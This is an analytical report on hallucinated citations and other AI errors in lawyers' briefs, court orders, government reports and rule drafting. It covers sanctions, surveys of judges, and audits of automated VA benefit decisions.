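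Lawyers make mistakes too. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test of 210 legal research questions. Lawyers working without AI averaged 71% accuracy, and four AI products, including ChatGPT, averaged 80%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A tool that is more accurate than lawyers on average can still make a kind of error that lawyers almost never made, and the opposing side may be less prepared for that error.

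Free chatbots matter more for people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive models that powered the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or attached the wrong name to a real case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

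This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent fall in cases. But GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the fall came in 2026. Repeating the experiment on the free models of 2026 would show whether they have improved enough to explain the fall.

Cheap current models still tend to guess when they should decline to answer. Demir showed models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the court was citing. In 1,670 of the questions, the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six inexpensive language models, including an old one, picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. They could not search for the cases and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best models with search would probably do better. Wrong citations fell by half when an answer was accepted only if a second, different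 kind of model agreed.

AI can also do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that GPT-5, when allowed to search legal databases, found every nonexistent citation they had planted in old briefs. It also caught 84% of the misdescribed cases. But the overall scores in their full paper imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer might accept that many false alarms to catch the fakes, but a court clerk screening thousands of filings might not.

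### Do sanctions deter?

The heaviest penalties have grown since *Mata*. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon imposed fees and penalties of about $110,000 after lawyers deleted fake cases from a brief but left in the legal claims that relied on them. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

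Such cases are unusual. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*. In the earlier example of a lawyer with 20 citations to check, the penalty had to exceed $20,000 for checking to be worthwhile. Embarrassment and lost clients may hurt a lawyer more than the fine, but the database does not record them.

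Langham's figures for the United States show how the response changed in a year.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the database | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Involving people without a lawyer | 308 | 405 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 | 21 |

The share of decisions with a monetary sanction fell from 19% to 9%, although the largest penalties grew. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine, because courts often order a lawyer to explain the citations before deciding on a penalty. But a lawyer reading these numbers would not conclude that punishment had become more likely.

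The table also provides a rough test of whether penalties deter lawyers. Better models should reduce invented sources in everyone's filings, but only lawyers face suspension and professional discipline. If those penalties were working, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen, but it only went from 40% to 38%. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people, which would hide the effect. A better test would compare similar courts before and after one of them raised its penalties, using random checks of filings instead of reported cases.

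Some lawyers were not deterred. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Pfefferkorn found a family lawyer accused in four cases within 30 days. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer's papers included 23 fake citations, many filed after a warning, and the lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. One federal judge concluded that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But in these cases judges see only the lawyers whom sanctions failed to deter, not those who read about a fine and started checking their citations.

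Courts also give lighter penalties to lawyers who own up. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases that led to sanctions and found that many judges said admitting AI use was the simplest way to reduce a sanction. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and said that being more forthcoming would probably have led to a lesser penalty. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct errors quickly, which limits the harm, but it also lowers the expected penalty for not checking in the first place.

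Some states are adding explicit duties to check citations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the sources they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing must vouch for its citations and quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar change to another state's court rules. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certification for AI but decided against it. These rules do not make checking quicker. Lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, so the rules will help most if they inform people who did not know the risk.

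Judges have also begun to expect opposing lawyers to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations, but refused to award the opposing side its legal costs because its lawyers had not noticed the fakes or alerted the court. That gives opponents a reason to check, and lawyers who expect to be checked have more reason to verify their own filings. But Liu and colleagues note that the work then falls on people who did not cause the problem, and an opponent without a lawyer may be unable to do it. If more opponents checked, reported cases could rise even as the number of fakes fell.

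### Government reports

In court, the opposing side has a reason to check a brief for fake cases. Nobody has that role for government reports, and several government reports have been published with invented references.

In 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the references, disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

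The corrected version did not reassure Rudge. In some places it replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which Rudge took as a sign that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. If so, the conclusions came before the evidence cited for them. The recommendations may still have been sound, since much of the review concerned the computer system itself, but readers could not confirm that from the references.

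In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked its more than 500 citations and found seven studies that did not exist. An epidemiologist named as the lead author of one said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* found that some references contained traces of markers that ChatGPT inserts. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version, in which NOTUS found further errors. The health department maintained that the report's substance was the same, and the commission published its strategy that September.

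The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such cases. In one, CBC News reported in September 2025 that a ten-year plan for the province's schools cited at least 15 sources that nobody could find. One was a film that appears only as a made-up example in a university's citation guide. The plan called for teaching students to use AI ethically. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors and said it would correct them, but announced no changes to the plan's recommendations.

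Two months later the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found false citations in a health staffing plan for which the province had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, promised to correct them and stood by its recommendations. Consulting firms have had the same problem in their own publications. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that a KPMG study of AI was full of hallucinations.

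In all four government cases, outsiders found the errors after publication, and authors or officials corrected the references, or promised to, but kept the recommendations. Any reader could have spotted the missing sources in an afternoon, including the people who commissioned the reports. A government could require its contractors to supply a working link or a copy of every source, and hold back part of the fee until someone had checked a sample. That would catch invented references, but not real ones that fail to support the claims they are cited for.

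These cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Reporters look hardest at controversial or expensive documents, and they can't catch a report this way if it has no references. Officials may also have withdrawn other drafts after finding fake references, in which case internal checks work better than the published failures suggest.

### Drafting rules with AI

An error in a regulation can do more damage than one in a report, because people have to obey regulations. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, whose responsibilities include the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. According to ProPublica, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general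 counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told a meeting that the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules and wanted ones that were "good enough".

ProPublica also reported that the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. ProPublica did not identify an error in a published rule, so there was nothing to correct and no sign that the department had changed its policy. Supporters of the plan could reasonably point out that rules often take years to write and that delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths. Much of a rule's text is also routine. The risk is greatest where the drafter must understand how a requirement will work in practice. For example, a poorly drafted exemption could cover many vehicles that it should not.

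A US agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency fails to justify. People can use both processes to override a bad draft, but this depends on outsiders having the time and expertise to find the mistake. If the department produced rules several times faster, they would have several times as much to read.

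## When courts issue rulings that contain AI errors

A judge can reject a brief that cites invented cases. If the judge instead signs an order that cites them, the order takes effect, and people must obey it until that court withdraws it or a higher court sets it aside.

### How federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 US federal judges, chosen at random within each type of court from a list of 1,738 active judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges said they drafted orders or other case documents with AI, and two said they used it to make decisions.

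Those answers are not fully reliable. Fifteen judges who had reported using one of the listed tools later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three who had reported weekly use. Some may not count AI research inside a familiar legal database as using AI.

The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem than the margin of error of about nine percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so. The rate for the whole sample would be 14% if none of the 390 used AI and 91% if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. If they were half as likely to use AI as the judges who replied, the rate would be about 38%, and most federal judges would not have used it at all.

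The survey also asked about AI use in chambers, the office where law clerks (usually recent graduates) and interns work for a judge. A third of judges permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. These categories overlap in practice. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI did not let it write any part of an order, and one who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. About 61% of judges said that court administrators had not offered them training or that they were not sure whether they had. Three-quarters of those who remembered an offer had attended.

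Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. About 45% said that nobody else in their chambers used AI, while others said they didn't know. One judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI for a memo on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. The clerk recognised the fakes easily, having already done the research by hand, but a clerk who started with the AI would have had nothing to compare them with.

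### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops enforcement while the court prepares for a fuller hearing.

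The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, including "critical race theory". It cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". It also stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had cancelled programmes because of the law.

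Two days later, the state's lawyers asked the court to clarify the order. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the court's response made the errors harder to trace. The court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, without explaining the change. The state asked the court to restore the original and mark it as superseded, but the court refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical".

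In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask Wingate whether AI had been used. Wingate replied, through the federal courts' administrative office, that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". He said someone had then docketed the early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

That account explains the first order better than the second. The replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to another federal appeals court. The state had already warned the court that its first order contained invented material, and the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the *Cousins* citation that same month, but the court left it in place.

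By the time the state's appeal reached the Fifth Circuit, Wingate had issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction against parts of the law. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reported that one of the appeals judges asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Only Wingate, if anyone, could have answered that question.

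On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal appeals panel set aside the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case from Judge Henry Wingate. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the panel calling the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The panel described reassignment as an extraordinary power that the court rarely uses. In a footnote, it said it was "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion, because Wingate had kept the order from public view. Without that copy, the appeals judges would have seen only the corrected version, which contained a single fake case.

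The majority set aside the injunction partly because of the AI errors and partly because it thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It might have done so even if every citation had been real. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the closing paragraph, which set out the result. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. If a later court finds it unconstitutional, the plaintiffs will have lost their protection in the meantime partly because of mistakes made in Wingate's chambers.

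The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier, the same court had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for an unverified AI-written brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). Appeals courts correct rulings and leave complaints about judges' conduct to a separate process, which helps explain the difference. As a result, a judge with life tenure risks mostly embarrassment, though that may be a strong deterrent for some. One judge in the Northwestern survey wrote that they would give "serious consideration to resigning" if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations.

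### An opinion withdrawn in New Jersey

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had a similar problem the same summer but handled it differently. On 30 June 2025 he issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants, among other errors. A lawyer for the company wrote to the court about them on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, which anyone reading the docket could see.

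Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT, violating a chambers policy that the judge had given only verbally. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals then put the ban on AI drafting in writing and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached.

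Wingate's rule seems the better protection against fake cases because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, whether a person or an AI suggested it. A ban works only if staff obey it, and the intern had already broken one. But a printout doesn't prove that anyone read the case, and it would not have exposed the invented plaintiffs or declarations. A reviewer could find those only by comparing the order with the case file.

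### Fake cases in orders that lawyers drafted

A judge who never uses AI can still sign a ruling that contains AI errors if a lawyer used AI to draft it. American trial judges often ask one side's lawyer to write up a ruling as a proposed order, which the judge may edit before signing. This saves the court time. The lawyer has a reason to make the order thorough, but also to fill it with legal authority that favors the winning side.

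Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence in Georgia for chasing and fatally shooting a driver. She asked for a new trial, and a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request in a brief that cited nonexistent cases. The trial court denied the request on 12 September 2025, in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. The state's supreme court identified nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Leslie later listed 12 more bad citations in the prosecution's trial-court filings. The full decision is in FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*.

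Law&Crime reports that the prosecution's draft order ran to 37 pages and the version the judge signed ran to 33. Whoever edited the draft left the fake cases in, so editing is poor evidence that anyone has checked a draft's sources.

The justices raised the problem themselves. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the chief justice asked Leslie about the citations after both sides had finished their oral arguments in March 2026. Leslie said the fakes had not been in the submitted draft, but nine days later admitted using AI for the briefs and the proposed order without verifying its citations. In May the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, threw out the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. By then Payne had spent almost eight months appealing against an order the court could not use, and the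 justices had still not ruled on the merits.

In the California case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, after separating from Leslie Munoz, whose cousin, Roxanne Bonar, acted as Munoz's lawyer for free. Munoz's written statement relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision about emotional well-being in custody disputes. Munoz later said the citation came from a Reddit article sent by a friend. A court commissioner ruled for Munoz in September 2024 and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and a second nonexistent case, and the commissioner signed it.

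Torres's side pointed out the fakes only after an appeals court had dismissed the appeal in August 2025 for lack of a brief. Bonar insisted that both cases were real and supplied more false details about *Twigg*, including a date. When the appeals court asked for a copy of the case, she admitted that it did not exist and explained that she had assumed somebody had vetted it because it appeared in the court's official record. The opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, does not establish whether AI invented *Twigg*, but Bonar conceded at the hearing that the later details might have come from AI tools.

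Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how the citation gained credibility at each step because each person trusted the one before. If, for example, three people check an order and each catches half the fake citations that reach them, one fake in eight gets through. If the second and third people skip the check because they assume the first has done it, half the fakes get through. A court's signature makes the next reader even less likely to check.

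The Indian press has made similar allegations about a tax tribunal in Bengaluru. In December 2024, the tribunal ruled against a trust in an order that reportedly relied on court judgments nobody could find, and it recalled the order soon afterwards. The judgments allegedly came from ChatGPT, but that claim should carry less weight than the admissions in the American cases.

### Whether a fake citation should undo a ruling

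Payne got a new ruling, but Torres did not. The California court agreed that the commissioner had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but held that Torres had forfeited the right to complain because his lawyer had drafted the order and never objected. It left the order in place and required Bonar to pay $5,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) notes that the court gave particular weight to the duty of Torres's lawyer to verify the citations.

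In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon, the managing attorney at another California appeals court, argues for a much stricter rule. Appeals courts normally ask whether an error affected the result. Mixon thinks they should automatically reverse rulings that rely on invented authority, because a higher court cannot review reasoning based on law that doesn't exist.

The argument is strong where the fake case supplied the legal rule, but weaker where the order has another basis. The commissioner had also found that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra after a year without visits, and that finding did not depend on *Twigg*. Leslie made a similar claim in Georgia. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* quotes an affidavit in which she told the court that, to the best of her understanding, the prosecution's legal positions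 were unaffected. A prosecutor facing punishment is not the best judge of that, but real cases might well support the same result.

Automatic reversal would also give a losing lawyer who drafts the court's order an incentive to include a fake case, say nothing, and use it to overturn the ruling later. The forfeiture rule prevents this, but it also penalizes clients for their lawyers' carelessness.

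Georgia's solution is a reasonable compromise. The trial judge must rewrite the order using real law, and the same side may still win. But a judge who has already decided may look for genuine cases to support the old conclusion. The academic who exposed the fake references in Deloitte's Australian report had the same worry about its corrected version. Giving the case to a new judge, as the Fifth Circuit did, avoids this problem but takes longer and costs the parties more.

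### Who noticed, and how quickly

In every one of these cases, somebody outside the judge's chambers raised the error.

| Ruling | Who raised the error | Time after the ruling | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, original order | The state's lawyers | 2 days | Wingate replaced it |
| Mississippi, replacement order | Reporters | Less than two weeks | The fake case stayed in |
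| New Jersey | The company's lawyers | 22 days | Neals withdrew it |
| Georgia | The state's supreme court | 6 months | The supreme court threw it out |
| California | The losing side's lawyer | More than 10 months | The appeals court upheld it |

The table contains only errors that got past chambers and that someone later noticed. If a clerk spots a fake case in a draft and deletes it, nobody outside chambers hears about it, so the table does not show that judges' own reviews usually fail.

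The table does suggest that some kinds of error are easier to notice than others. The state's lawyers knew who had sued them, so they noticed the 11 unknown plaintiffs immediately. A lawyer can also tell when a quotation attributed to their own client is wrong. But a fake case name looks like any other unfamiliar name until somebody searches for it, and errors that consisted only of fake case citations survived for months in Georgia and California.

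Noticing an error was also not enough to correct it. Reporters rightly doubted *Cousins* within days, but they had no power to change the order. The state had a formal override through its right to appeal, and it had plenty of lawyers, but 15 months still passed between the first order and the appeals court's decision. Much of that delay was normal for an appeal.

Courts rely heavily on opponents to catch AI errors. A judge in the survey who handles between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time doubted that he or she would find hallucinated citations unless the other side pointed them out. But opposing lawyers are busy too, and they may not check. After the *Noland* case, in which a California lawyer had filed invented quotations, the opposing lawyer told the Daily Journal, "I never thought to check his cites" (*State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*).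 When a plaintiff asks for a default judgment, there may be no opponent to check the filing.

If nobody had checked, Payne would have remained in prison under an order whose legal support was partly made up, and nothing in the order would have revealed this. In Mississippi, an order that misquoted the law it blocked would have stayed on the record. The fabrications could also have spread, since lawyers and research tools draw on past rulings. Bonar was already defending *Twigg* partly because the trial court had cited it.

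### The case for AI in chambers

The judges in the Northwestern survey were almost evenly divided between optimism and concern. Magistrate judges, who handle much of the federal courts' preliminary work, were the most favourable of the three groups large enough to compare, with 47% optimistic and 30% concerned.

The optimists wanted AI to summarise long transcripts, build chronologies, draft short routine orders and find where a witness said something in a large file. Few wanted it to decide cases. Some judges hoped it could decipher handwritten filings from people without lawyers, or spot fake citations in briefs. One judge called the judiciary "woefully behind" in adopting safe tools and training. Another had an informal policy that clerks and lawyers could get their research from AI, books or a cousin, as long as the arguments had merit and the cited cases were real.

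The best argument for this view is that courts without AI also make mistakes, which a ban on AI would not fix. The Los Angeles court had approved defective requests for default judgments, and law students reviewed such requests faster and more accurately with an AI assistant. A ban would also do nothing about slow courts, which harm people by making them wait months for rulings on their homes, debts or liberty.

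But the benefit depends on how easily a judge can check the output. One judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Someone has to read the transcript to catch that error, unless the summary links each statement to a page. Judges may also trust legal databases too much. One hoped to be allowed to use the AI features of Westlaw or Lexis, and was confident that the cases they found would be genuine. In tests, those tools often misstated what a real case decided.

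Other judges worried about deskilling. One pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030, and may arrive having done less of their own reading and writing. That would weaken the review that both Wingate and Neals now depend on. This is a prediction, and the survey has no evidence on whether clerks' skills have declined.

Judges who talk openly about using AI can also attract suspicion. In a February 2026 opinion, the Fifth Circuit remarked on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a Texas election case. The court was unsure whether this was the case under appeal, but warned against any public perception that judges outsource their judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly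 Used AI*, identifies the judge as Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the Northwestern survey, and argues that the newspaper article did not support the insinuation. Whoever is right, the exchange gives judges a reason to keep quiet about using AI, which would make the parties less likely to know that a ruling needed a closer look.

### Rules for judges and their staff

The federal courts' guidance is light. An advisory task force issued suggestions on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's order. They allow judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and recommend that users consider whether to disclose that use. The administrative office described the suggestions as temporary while the courts develop permanent policies.

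California has a more specific standard. Since September 2025, it has said that judges who use generative AI in deciding cases should take reasonable steps to verify the material, including anything others prepared for them, and to correct hallucinations. A related rule requires courts that permit generative AI to impose the same duty on judges and staff. It is unclear whether either would have helped in the dispute over Kyra, because there is no sign that the commissioner used AI. A week after its decision, the appeals court added a footnote making this point and stressing that judges and staff who don't use AI must also verify the citations in proposed orders. Georgia's supreme court gave the state's trial judges similar advice.

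This kind of advice gives busy judges more work without making that work quicker. Software could help, because the false alarms that GPT-5 raised in the citation-checking tests would be tolerable when checking a single order. Courts could also require the lawyer who drafts a proposed order to attach a copy of each cited case with the relevant passage marked. The lawyer would then do most of the work, and the judge could check the citations in minutes before signing.

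## Audits of automated decisions on benefits and health care

People who receive a decision about a government benefit usually have nothing to compare it with, and no opposing lawyer who may spot a mistake, as there would be in court. Mistakes therefore tend to surface when auditors redo a sample of files or when somebody forces an agency to release its records. Veterans' benefits and Medicare have both had this kind of scrutiny in 2026. The US food aid programme shows how the choice of what to measure can affect which errors an agency tries to fix.

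### Death benefits granted without a human

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) makes monthly payments to survivors of veterans who died of an injury or illness connected to their military service. Since about 2020, software has decided some of these claims. It scans the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets the rules, the software grants the payment and writes the decision and the letter without an employee's involvement. Other claims go to an employee. The software cannot refuse a claim, which protects survivors from being wrongly denied by it.

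VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. VA OIG, the department's inspector general and an independent auditor, drew two random samples of 80 grants each. It sampled deaths that high blood pressure had caused or contributed to separately from all other deaths, because early tests had suggested more errors in the high blood pressure cases. Those cases made up half the combined sample but only about an eighth of all the grants, so the auditors weighted the results to reflect each group's share of the grants.

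| Problem | Found in the 160 sampled | Best estimate for all 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the full explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

The inspector general reported that "at least" 2% of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The auditors used these cautious minimums because they had found only nine such cases. Their best estimate was 418 grants (about 5%) and $6.7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 124 to 713 grants. The 2% figure is therefore probably less than half the true error rate.

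Some of the nine survivors should not have been paid, because the veteran's death was unrelated to military service or because the software had not verified that the claimant was eligible. Other errors involved the wrong start date or a missing supplement for a caregiver. The $2.7 million includes both underpayments and overpayments.

In most of the sampled cases the evidence supported the grant, and some of the other defects were trivial, such as a summary sheet in the wrong order. Leaving findings out of the letters is more serious, because a finding in the survivor's favour, such as that the death was connected to service, binds later VA decision-makers unless it was clearly and unmistakably wrong. The letters referred instead to a generic attachment about the law. If VA later questions the payments, the survivor may not know what the department has already accepted. A survivor who was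 paid from the wrong date would also struggle to notice the error from a letter that listed "the application" without saying when VA received it.

The lawyer Hillan Sosa told WHQR (2026), a North Carolina radio station, that a refusal letter that lacks legally required items is not final, so the survivor can ask VA to decide the claim now. That could help people whose claims an employee refused, but only if they know what the letter should have contained.

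The auditors did not draw a matching sample of claims that employees had decided, so the review cannot show whether people do this work better than the software. VA staff told the auditors that employees often left out the full explanation too.

### A fault reported in 2020

In April 2020, around the time the software came into use, a VA analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions were listing only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office closed the report that month without changing anything. It reasoned that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate, which together would satisfy the law. The auditors found the same fault in the 2023–24 decisions and similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

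The analyst noticed the error in time but had no authority to change the rule. Correcting the template once would have fixed about 8,000 decisions a year.

VA's own quality reviews did not catch the fault because they used a weaker checklist for automated decisions. Reviewers of employees' work check the summary of evidence, the research and the reasoning, while reviewers of automated decisions mainly check whether the software read the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to grant the claim. They did not check whether the letter contained everything the law requires.

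The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that runs the programme, replied that checklists for employees are designed to catch "human variance", which rule-based software does not have. An employee may leave something out of only some letters, while the software makes the same omission every time. That consistency justifies checking fewer letters, but not checking less of each one. Comparing a single automated decision with the full checklist would have revealed a defect present in all 160.

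The auditors briefed VBA on their preliminary findings in March 2025. That same month, VA removed the requirement for a full explanation from its manual, for both employees and the software. The change eliminated a defect that the auditors had estimated was present in at least 7,900 decisions, but it did not improve those decisions. The auditors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but the manual still requires more detail in complicated cases, and the software cannot identify those cases. An agency can improve its compliance this way only when it wrote the rule itself. VA cannot remove the requirement to report favourable findings, because Congress put it in a statute.

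### A law that discouraged end-to-end automation

In 2022 Congress passed the PACT Act, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Expecting a surge of claims, Congress also told VA to submit a plan for modernising its computer systems and to describe how the plan would incorporate certain principles. These included that automation "should not be end-to-end", that employees should continue making the decisions to approve claims, and that automation should not weaken due process or VA's duty to notify claimants.

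VA submitted the plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. Neither document disclosed that software was granting death benefits with no human involvement. Congress can override the practice for the whole system by changing the law or withholding money, but only if it knows the practice exists.

VBA's lawyers had advised in August 2022, a week before the bill became law, that the principles were "aspirational and permissive" and would not stop VA from paying certain survivors automatically. That is a reasonable reading of the word "should", and the law required only a description. But the inspector general found that description lacking. VBA agreed to consult its lawyers again.

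VBA also rejected the finding that its decisions were legally deficient. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and lets VA put them in either the decision or the letter. The auditors answered that VBA's own staff had agreed with the errors the auditors identified. VBA also complained that the auditors had not explained why high blood pressure claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had never concluded this and had only sampled more of those claims to test it. VBA accepted the recommendation to revise its checklist and set a target of 31 October 2026 for better letters on a new software platform.

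VBA has a good argument for automation. It has granted a related survivors' benefit automatically since 2014, under a process that Congress later wrote into law, and fast decisions help bereaved families. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, a group that helps people with claims, told Task & Purpose that he supported automation for rule-based claims but wanted enough human oversight to catch errors. For the death benefit, the inspector general's evidence supports fixing the letters and the checks more than returning every simple claim to an employee.

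Automation is harder to justify when software can deny claims as well as approve them. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes an earlier audit in which the inspector general examined 12,500 automated claims for veterans' burial costs. The software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly. But it mishandled the cost of transporting the body in an estimated 79% of claims, sometimes denying reimbursement when it should have referred the claim to an employee. About 2,000 families were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million, or less than $1,000 each on average. A family that has just paid for a funeral may not contest an underpayment that small.

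### A claims tool that leaves the decision to staff

For disability claims, which are much more numerous and complicated, VA keeps a human involved in the decision. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches a veteran's medical and service records, which can run to thousands of pages, and summarizes them for the employee. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), the employee sees screens showing which legal conditions the veteran has met. Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told Congress in April 2026 that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim".

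The average time VA took to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days in April 2026. Paul Shute, who used to direct the automation of benefits at VA, told The War Horse, a military news site, that gathering and interpreting evidence had taken up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. A tool that shortens this stage could plausibly account for much of the improvement. But VA had also hired thousands of claims processors before 2025 and later required overtime, so the tool is not the only cause.

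VA also reported that accuracy had risen to 94%, its highest in two years but below its target of 98%. That figure is the share of individual issues decided correctly, such as whether a knee injury is connected to service. The share of whole claims decided without an error was 83%, which is consistent with the first figure. If a claim contains three issues and each has an independent 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or about 83%. VBA argues that the figure for issues shows more precisely where the problems are. For a veteran with several conditions, the figure for claims is a better guide to whether something in the decision will be wrong.

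Reported accuracy was about 97% in early 2022, before VA hired thousands of inexperienced employees. It fell to 90% and later recovered. Some of the recovery may reflect those employees learning the job. The tool has also improved. In 2023 the inspector general found inaccurate ratings in 27% of high blood pressure claims that had gone through an early version (Kime, in *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*). VA made changes, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

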